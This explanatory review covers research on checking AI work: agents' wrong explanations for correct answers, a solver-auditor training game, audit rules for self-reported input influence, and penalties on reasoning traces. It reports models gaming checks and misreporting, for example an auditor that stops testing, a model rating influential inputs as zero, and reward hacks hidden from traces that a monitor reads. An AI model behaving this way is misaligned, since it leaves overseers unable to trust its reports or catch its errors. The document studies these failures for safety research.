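In research, the explanation often matters more than the result because people use it to predict what will happen elsewhere. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) had coding agents analyse a simulated particle detector in ice and find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of the light each produces. Eulig calls it "correct answer, wrong mechanism" when an agent's result holds up on its own data but its explanation contradicts those data or claims more than they support.

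Three of the five agents that worked without hints made the same error. They measured the share of photons (light particles) that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At a distance of 10 metres, the average was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, a clear separation. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper burst of light at the start, but muons actually do, with 37% of their photons arriving in the first nanosecond compared with 17% for electrons. Electrons scored higher on the agents' measure because an electron event has about eight times as many photons, and a few very late photons stretch the event so that nearly all the rest fall into its first quarter. At 25 metres, both particles leave only about four photons, and the measure gives 51% for each.

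The agents' result would match an answer key for 10 metres. Eulig proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction about a setting that the agent didn't use to support it, then checking the data there. For instance, if an agent claims that muon light always spreads out more than electron light, the tester compares the two at another distance. This caught four of the seven cases he found. For the other three, the agents just described, he had to calculate the correct measure from the same data, which works only when someone already knows what that measure is.

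The seven cases are 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for the Gemini models. The full text excludes one run in which the agent claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, because recalculating the separation from the agent's data gave an AUROC of 56%, close to guessing. Both the result and the explanation were wrong in that run, so checking the result would have exposed the error.

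Eulig labelled all the runs himself and designed the two checks afterwards, so the checks' perfect score on these seven cases doesn't show how well they would do on new ones. Because he had so few runs, all in a single simulation, he claims only that the failure exists and doesn't estimate how common it is. Passing a check also proves little, since a wrong explanation may still predict correctly at every distance tested.

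## What happens when checks are used in training

Most of the checks described so far measured solvers that had no reason to avoid them. When a developer uses a check as a reward, training changes the solver in whatever way raises its score. The solver may do better work, but it may also stop attempting hard tasks or producing the sign the check detects. If the developer trains the verifier as well, the verifier can learn to stop checking.

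### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues tried their solver-auditor game on programming tasks. The solver, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor starts as a copy of the same model. It reads the task and the program, then either writes one test intended to make the program fail or abstains. The researchers run that test and use the benchmark's own tests to decide whether the program is correct.

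In each of 80 training rounds, the solver trains for 75 steps against a frozen auditor, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps against a frozen solver. Before each round, a controller picks one of eight reward profiles, which set the reward for every outcome. After the round, it scores the results on held-out tasks using a separate set of values that expresses what the developer wants. It then becomes more likely to pick profiles that have recently scored well. The table compares the developer's values with the default profile. The other seven profiles are variations of the default.

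| Outcome | Value to the developer | Solver's default reward | Auditor's default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| right program, auditor abstains | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| right program, auditor raises a false alarm | −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| wrong program, auditor's test exposes it | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| wrong program, auditor's test misses the error | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| wrong program, auditor abstains | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
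| solver abstains | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

With the controller, the share of wrong programs among all samples on held-out tasks fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share hardly changed in three comparison runs, ending at 59.8% when the default profile stayed fixed, 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 for both models, and 62.2% when only the solver was trained.

Most of the improvement came from declining tasks. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every task, 58% of its programs failed, only slightly fewer than the 61.9% at the start of training. On the tasks it would normally have declined, 86% of its programs failed, so it had learned fairly well which tasks to decline. These figures imply that it declined roughly a third of the samples and gave up about 5 correct programs per 100 samples.

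### The auditor that stopped checking

With the default profile fixed, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time midway through training. The researchers interpret this as the problem their theory predicts, in which the auditor loses its reason to check as the solver looks more reliable. But the solver in this run still wrote wrong programs about 60% of the time on held-out tasks.

The default rewards may be a simpler cause. The auditor never loses points for abstaining, but it loses 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for a test that isn't valid code. An auditor that is bad at writing tests therefore scores best by writing none.

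Once the auditor stops reporting mistakes, the solver has no reason to abstain either. An undetected mistake and an abstention both earn 0.1, so the solver should attempt a program whenever it has any chance of being right. If the auditor exposed half of all wrong programs, the solver would do better to abstain whenever its chance of being right was below about 38%.

The other two comparison runs share this feature, since mistakes and abstentions both earned 0 in them. In the run with the controller, abstaining earned an average of about 0.17 over the 80 rounds and an undetected mistake about 0.02. The comparison therefore mixes two changes, because the controller both adapted the rewards and made abstaining earn more than an undetected mistake. The earlier evidence on guessing suggests that the second change would reduce wrong answers by itself. The controller chose each of the eight profiles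 between 8 and 11 times and ended with almost equal estimates for all of them, so it hardly favoured any. A run that picked profiles at random, or one that kept a single profile favouring abstention, would show how much the adaptation contributed.

Rewarding abstention isn't enough by itself, however. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of held-out samples and wrote correct programs for 1.5%. With that reward, abstaining is better only when the chance of success is below 10%. A solver that attempted every task and got a third of them right would have received about three times as much reward. In the run with the controller, either the auditor or the changing rewards kept the solver from abstaining on nearly everything.

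### What the caution cost

The researchers also tested the models on 400 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The solver trained with the controller wrote wrong programs for 56.75% of them, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But it abstained much more often than the other models, and it solved fewer problems than the solver trained with 0-or-1 rewards. When forced to answer, it failed on 85% of the problems, about the same as the untrained model, so training had taught it when to abstain on unfamiliar problems but had not made it better at programming.

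The trained model chose well when to abstain even on these new tasks: when it was forced to answer the ones it had declined, 99% of its answers failed. Yet it scored worse than the untrained model under the developer's own values. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training tasks and the new ones, but the values are also part of the cause. The paper says that abstaining should be preferable to an incorrect attempt, but its table gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor exposes and only 0.1 for an abstention. If the auditor exposes more than about 73% of wrong programs, a solver scores higher on average by submitting a wrong program than by abstaining.

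Other tests suggest that training the solver mattered more than training the auditor. The researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training and scored each pair by the developer's values. The untrained pair scored −0.05. Replacing only the solver with its final version raised the score to 0.18, while replacing only the auditor raised it to 0.09. The auditor performed best about a quarter of the way through training. Its tests were also of limited use for repairing programs. When the solver revised its programs using the auditor's feedback, it fixed 10 and broke 13 that had been correct. The solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1 fixed 15 and broke 4.

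All these results come from one training run per method, so a lucky random seed could account for part of the difference, though probably not for a halving of wrong programs. Each run used the same number of training steps, but the runs with an auditor needed extra computing to generate and execute its tests.

### Reviewing what the auditor passes

The researchers tested every program, so they could see that their auditor had stopped reporting errors. Where the truth is hard to establish, an auditor that has stopped reporting errors looks the same as one that has no errors to report. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way around this but don't test it. The auditor screens every answer using few resources. A more resource-intensive judge, such as a person or a debate between models, then reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The system makes the random choice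 only after the answer and the flag are fixed, and hides it from both models, so neither can behave well only when a review is coming.

If a random review exposes a mistake that the auditor passed, both models can lose reward, so the auditor can no longer stay silent without risk, as it could under the default profile. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to a 2012 result by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for the monitor to find.

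Random review also lets the developer estimate how many answers are wrong. The judge reviews every suspicious answer but only a few of the rest, so the reviewed answers are not a representative sample. The estimate corrects for this by dividing each verdict by the probability that the judge would review that answer. Suppose the solver submits 1,000 answers, the auditor flags 100, and the judge reviews all of those and a random 5% of the other 900. Each wrong answer among the flagged ones then counts as 1, and each wrong answer found in the random sample counts as 20.

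| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Judged wrong | Weight of each | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| not flagged | 900 | 45 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| total | 1,000 | 145 | 89 | | 260 |

The judge rejected 89 of the 145 answers it reviewed, or 61%, but the weighted estimate for all 1,000 answers is 26%. If the auditor stopped flagging answers, the judge would review about 50 and reject about 13. Each rejection would count as 20, so the estimate would still be about 26%.

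Small samples make this estimate imprecise. Each unflagged answer that the judge marks wrong raises it by 2 percentage points, and chance alone would typically shift it by about 6 points in either direction. The estimate also relies on the judge's verdicts, so a solver that learns to persuade the judge will lower the estimated error rate without making fewer errors.

A random review rate that is high enough for measurement can still be far too low to deter the solver. With the example payoffs from the solver-auditor game and a judge that is always right, deterrence requires at least 25% of wrong answers to reach the judge. If the auditor flags nothing, random review at 5% is too low unless the developer widens the penalty gap from 2 to more than 10. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers, 62% of them reach the judge, well above the required 25%. Random review mainly serves to keep the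 auditor working, and the auditor's flags provide most of the deterrence.

### Reports that decide what gets checked

A developer can also ask the solver what to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this can backfire. In their set-up, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. For a question about which of two candidates a manager will hire, the parts might include the candidates' identities, their punctuality and the requirements of the job. The verifier checks a rating by changing that part of the input several times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its rating and the measured influence.

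The verifier can check only some of the ratings. If it checks each part in proportion to the rating the model gave it, because highly rated parts seem to matter most, it never checks a part rated 0. The model can then avoid all checks, without penalty, by rating everything 0.

Even an honest model loses points, because the measurements are noisy. Suppose changing one part of the input changes the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three changes. The measured influence will be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, never the true 1/2. An honest rating of 0.5 therefore loses about 0.083 on average, so under proportional checking a model that rates honestly scores lower than one that stays silent.

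The remedy is to use part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the ratings. In the next table, a question has two parts that each change the answer half the time, and the verifier makes at most one check per question.

| Share of the budget spent regardless of the ratings | Average loss with honest ratings | Average loss with all ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
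| 25% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Honesty is the better choice here only when the fixed share exceeds 25%. If the verifier tried ten changes per check instead of three, the threshold would fall to about 9%. The threshold therefore depends on how noisy the checks are.

Zhang and colleagues found that 10% was usually enough on their data. They simulated an agent that always gave the most profitable ratings, using measurements from five language models on four question sets. Under proportional checking, the agent rated 63.1% of the parts truthfully and reported the other 36.9% as having no influence. With a fixed share of 10%, about 98% of its ratings were truthful, and with checks that ignored the ratings, all of them were. Two other scoring rules gave the same pattern. The 10% share probably worked so well because many parts changed the answer either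 every time or never, so there was no noise to penalise honest ratings of them. The proof is narrower than the simulation because it compares honesty only with rating everything 0, not with partly distorted ratings.

The researchers also tried giving the model extra reward for each part that it rated above zero and the verifier checked. This replaced one kind of false report with another, because the simulated agent then gave ratings above zero, typically about 0.39, to parts that had no influence.

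These experiments did not train any models, and real models responded less clearly than the simulated agent. When a prompt listed several possible reports with the expected reward for each, the five models nearly always picked the one with the highest reward. The prompt told them to do this, so the result shows little more than that they can find the largest number in a list. When the prompt described only the checking rule, they chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they left out more under proportional checking, but Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence of a direction rather than a settled strategy. Training could produce a stronger effect, because it reinforces reports that earn high rewards whether or not the model can work out why they do.

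In one case, a model's answer to a question from BBQ, a test of social bias, changed when the researchers changed the identities of the people in it, yet the model gave identity a rating of 0. Proportional checking would never have tested that rating because it was 0.

The same problem could affect *confessions*, in which a model reports its own misconduct separately from its answer. If a confession lowers the reward for the answer, or is the only thing that triggers an inspection, training will favour not confessing. A developer could instead reward the confession only for its accuracy, and inspect some answers that come without one. Even then, a confession would probably leave out honest mistakes, as in work that Yona and colleagues cite.

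### Penalties on reasoning traces

A solver's reasoning trace is another kind of self-report, and verifiers use it to look for doubts and shortcuts that the answer leaves out. If training penalises a solver whenever its trace contains a doubt that its answer omits, the solver can avoid the penalty by adding the doubt to its answer or by leaving it out of the trace. Both changes earn the same reward, but the second makes the fault harder to detect. The confidence rewards described earlier don't have this weakness, because they compare the solver's stated confidence with whether its answer was right.

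Google measured such an effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, whose reward took the traces into account. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

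A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. As a rough example, suppose the model took 100 such shortcuts early in training and the number rose by 26%, in line with the features in its solutions. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in suspicious words would have come from the model saying less about the shortcuts it did mention, and only part from it no longer mentioning others.

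Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward no longer depended on the traces. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the traces caused the drop in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the cause of any increase in hacking, which can grow during training even without a penalty on traces.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company had accidentally let rewards depend on several models' reasoning traces (also called chains of thought, or CoT). The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the traces had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitoring to get worse if training puts enough pressure on traces, and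 continues to avoid grading them.

The two findings are compatible. Google's report describes direct pressure on the model's reasoning, and the researchers measured how openly the model discussed hacking, so they were likely to see an effect. Accidental grading that is weaker or aimed at something else may leave most of that discussion in place. When a company finds that its own mistake did no visible harm, outsiders should check the finding, and OpenAI did seek outside review. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety organisation Redwood Research says that it received an early draft and that OpenAI revised the draft to address the most important criticisms.

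Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on monitoring reasoning traces, so preventing such errors was not a top priority. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping this training pressure off its own traces, but OpenAI has had incidents that contradict this.

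A developer may also fail to notice how easily a model can alter its traces. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures this ability. The benchmark did not exist when the model was released, so nobody knew this at the time.
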